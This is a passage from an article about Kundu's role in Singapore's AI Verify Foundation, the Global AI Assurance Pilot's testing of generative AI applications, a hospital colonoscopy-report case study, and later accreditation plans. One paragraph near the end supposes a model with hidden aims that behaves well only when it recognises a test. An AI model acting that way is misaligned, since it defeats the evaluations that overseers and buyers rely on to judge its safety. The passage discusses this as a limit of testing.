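It also wants Singapore to have a market of independent testers. A hospital can download a testing tool for free, but it still has to decide what to test and what score is good enough. If it tests its own application, patients and regulators have to take its word for the result. A specialist firm can help with both problems if the hospital can tell which firms are competent. CDO Magazine credits Kundu with leading the creation of such an "AI testing ecosystem".

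At TruEra he had sold testing software. Now he worked for a public body that gave it away, so he had less to gain from promoting the need for it. But the foundation still aimed to get more organisations to test, which gave it a reason to stress the value of testing in its publications.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The foundation and IMDA launched the pilot in February 2025 and released the findings on 29 May, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The two organisations wanted to work out good practice for testing generative AI applications, prepare for an assurance market that might later have accreditation, and learn what testing tools should do next.

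They paired 17 deployers, the organisations putting an application to use, with 16 testing firms. Some pairs formed on their own, and the foundation matched the others. Two deployers had two testers each, and one testing firm, Ragas, gave advice without being paired with a deployer. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Taiwan. Every application had to be live or meant to go live, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in limited release and one was still in testing.

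Each deployer first named the risks that worried it most, then agreed with its tester on how to measure some of them. The table gives four examples from the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

| Deployer and tester | Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered; PwC | Drafts emails from wealth managers to clients | Inaccurate or erratic drafts | Rate of made-up or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts written from the same inputs |
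| Changi Airport; Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Answers visitors' questions | Refusing questions it should answer | Share of refused questions that were within its remit |
| MIND Interview; Fairly AI | Screens job candidates | Unfair bias | Outcomes compared by sex, by race and by the two together |
| Tookitaki; Resaro | Helps with anti-money-laundering work | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates, names and key instructions were present and correct |

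Inaccuracy was the most common concern, listed for 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content were listed for nine each, unfair bias for five and security for three. This order makes sense because most of the applications summarised documents, looked up answers or extracted data for an organisation's own staff, tasks that depend on getting the facts right.

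Testers used standard benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions with known answers, in only five cases, because no public benchmark covers the contents of one company's files. They simulated unusual situations in ten cases, used data specific to the application in nine, and tried "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to make it fail) in seven. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, much of it deciding what to test.

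That left little time for running the tests, and most testers used only a few hundred cases. If a chatbot answers 300 realistic questions without a mistake, its owner can be about 95% sure that it fails less than 1% of the time. But at 10,000 questions a day, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 bad answers daily. Rarer failures take far more cases to catch. For a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs around 92,000 prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI put the number at roughly 10,000 in a guest article in the pilot's report, but that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance. Two of the testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens of thousands of cases or more.

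IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, and it suited a project about methods. But the pilot therefore offers no evidence on how well the 17 applications worked, or on how often testing led a deployer to fix or withdraw one. The deployers also chose which risks to test, and a customer might have chosen differently.

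### One case: a hospital's colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had an application built on a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the lab report on any tissue removed, and picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). It then follows a set of American guidelines to recommend when the patient should come back.

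The hospital hoped to use the application widely without having someone check every summary, so it needed an automatic score it could trust. It had already tried a ready-made measure of summary quality from an open-source toolkit. Such measures may give every claim equal weight, so a summary that gets nine claims right and the number of polyps wrong could score 90%, even though that mistake might change the patient's care.

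SoftServe, a consulting company, tried a more detailed approach on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which medical experts had supplied the right answers:

- It compared the facts that the application extracted with the experts' facts.
- It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- It checked that the extracted facts agreed with one another. A report with no adenomas, a common type of polyp, should have no entry for the largest adenoma.
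- It turned the guidelines into ordinary computer code and checked whether the application's recommendation followed from them.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes some of what they learned. The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. For example, a patient should return early if a polyp is large or of a worrying tissue type. If the polyp is both, the application can misread its size and still recommend the right date. If the polyp is only large, the same mistake would make the recommended date too late. Testing only the final recommendations would miss this weakness.

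The exercise also found faults in the test itself, since the code lacked some of the guidelines' unusual cases. The case study also reports that extracting facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once. That result is harder to accept as it stands, because the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the answer key, which would count as correct whatever the method.

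The sample was small for a medical use. If the application had got 95 of 100 recommendations right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. With 950 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to between 93% and 96%. The case study mentions 1,000 examples as a target for later work. The test took only about 30 hours, so a larger one seems feasible, though busy doctors would have to supply the extra answers.

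The case study concluded that the hospital needed its experts both to set up the system and afterwards. To save their time, it suggested that the application send a case to a person when its confidence in a fact was low, and show the words in the report from which it took each fact. This is a sensible compromise, though it depends on the application's confidence being low when it is wrong.

### The starter kit

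IMDA published a draft "starter kit" alongside the pilot's findings and asked for public comments until 25 June 2025. The kit is a set of voluntary guidelines on testing applications built on language models. According to The Straits Times, it drew on the testing experience of people in the pilot. IMDA planned to release tools for the tests through Moonshot.

The draft covered four risks that had come up in the pilot: hallucination (made-up content), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attacks through a system's inputs. It left out breaches of rules that apply to a specific use, which had tied for second among deployers' concerns. A general guide can hardly cover the rules on investment advice in one country and on hiring in another, so each deployer still has to work this part out for itself.

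IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a later version, covers five risks. It also has guidance on how much testing is enough and what counts as a good score, two questions that the pilot's small samples had left open.

### Kundu's views on testing

In a 2025 interview with Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, Kundu argued for testing the whole application in its setting as well as the model inside it. A model that does well in general tests may still fail once a company connects it to old databases or gives it to users its makers did not have in mind. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities, many of which a general safety test written elsewhere would probably miss.

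The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* makes the same point about leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores. Its support is not quite independent, because the institute's head of policy also works for IMDA and now runs the foundation.

Kundu also wanted AI to be predictable. The AI Verify Foundation described the goal of its May 2025 event as AI that was reliable and even "boring and predictable". A bank can plan around a tool with known weaknesses more easily than around one that usually performs very well but occasionally makes absurd mistakes. Language models make this difficult because they can answer the same question differently on different days. In three of the pilot's cases, testers struggled to repeat their own results. Predictability is not enough by itself, since an application can consistently misread the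 same abbreviation.

He thought human experts were still necessary because the technology, he told The Straits Times, was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". In 2021 he had doubted that people who approve a model's outputs one after another would notice the rare mistake. The two views are compatible because experts in the pilot helped decide what to test, supplied correct answers and interpreted the results, which depends more on judgment than on sustained attention.

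Experts are expensive, however, and most testers also had a language model grade the application's answers. The AI Verify Foundation recommended this only if it was done carefully and people checked a sample of the grades. A "faithfulness" score, for example, can measure whether the source supports a statement or merely whether it doesn't contradict it. If a medical report doesn't mention family history and the summary says there is none, the summary fails by the first definition and passes by the second. Someone who knows medicine has to choose between them. The foundation found that organisations accepted in principle that they needed experts early on, but underestimated how much of the experts' time they would need.

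Such tests cannot establish some safety claims, however good the data and the experts. A behavioural test gives a system an input and checks what it does. This can support the claim that an application usually counts polyps correctly, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden aims or that it acts the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get the same marks as one that always behaved well. The pilot's advice to "look under the hood" does not solve this problem, because it means checking the steps inside an application, such as which facts the model extracted, rather than how the model itself works.

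This objection matters little for the pilot's aim of finding good practice for testing applications, since most deployers mainly wanted to know whether the output was accurate. It matters much more for the aim of building an assurance market, because a buyer may take a good report from a respected tester to mean that a system is safe, when the report shows only that the system did well on the tests its deployer chose.

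### What happened in Singapore after he left

Lee Wan Sie had succeeded Kundu as executive director by 19 November 2025, when *AI Assurance*, the AI Verify Foundation's report of a members' meeting, listed her in that role. She is also IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety and head of policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox continues the pilot's work of bringing deployers and testers together. Planning for a successor began under Kundu. The pilot's report promised to continue the collaboration in another form, perhaps as an "assurance clinic", and the first members of the next group had already signed up. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation. That total may well include the pilot, since its 17 applications and the latest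 group's 13 add up to 30. If so, more than half of the applications were tested during Kundu's time there.

Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, all deployers in the pilot, also joined the latest group. Their return is better evidence that deployers found the testing useful than anything in the pilot's report, though it would be more convincing if they had come back without an official scheme to join. The hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. The newer applications also include AI agents for hiring and accounting, and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support. Only three of the pilot's applications had used agents.

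Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, almost eight months after Kundu left. The programme is meant to recognise competent outside testers and set out what good testing looks like, and the foundation calls it the first of its kind in Asia. Accreditation had been one of the pilot's possible long-term results, and the pilot's participants asked for it. The foundation named six interested firms, five of which had been testers in the pilot: AIDX, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. The sixth, Asenion, was represented by Fion Lee-Madan, who had spoken for Fairly AI in the pilot's report.

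These firms have an obvious interest in an official mark of quality. Deployers could benefit too, since they have few other ways to judge a tester. But accrediting a firm doesn't by itself standardise its tests. Participants in the pilot wanted any two testers examining the same system to reach the same result, and that will take common measures as well as competent people.

### Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank

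Around the time he moved to ADCB in September 2025, Kundu called the Singapore job the "most meaningful stint of my career so far" on LinkedIn, Shapefin reported. He also wrote there that he was "excited, but also slightly nervous" about the new job, according to CDO Magazine.

The two publications differ on what the bank hired him to do. Shapefin wrote that he would oversee its AI projects, while CDO Magazine described him as leading its "AI and data agenda". Leading both would be closer to his old job at Standard Chartered, where he was in charge of data and AI. A chief AI officer without authority over data would have to rely on someone else for the records used to train the bank's models.

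About five weeks after he started, ADCB (2025) announced a transformation that would put AI "at the core of its business model". The bank tied it to a strategy dating from January 2025, so some of the planning probably happened before he arrived.

ADCB's list of senior officers includes Pedro Sousa Cardoso but not Kundu. According to the bank, Cardoso runs data platforms, analytics and AI strategy, which covers most of what CDO Magazine said Kundu would do. This overlap adds to the doubt about whether Kundu still holds his post. Cardoso also joined in 2025, but Shapefin's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Pedro Sousa Cardoso as Chief Digital Officer* did not include AI in his title. The bank may have added AI to his duties later, either because Kundu reports to him or because Kundu has left. Shapefin may also have shortened the title, in which case the two roles overlapped from the start.
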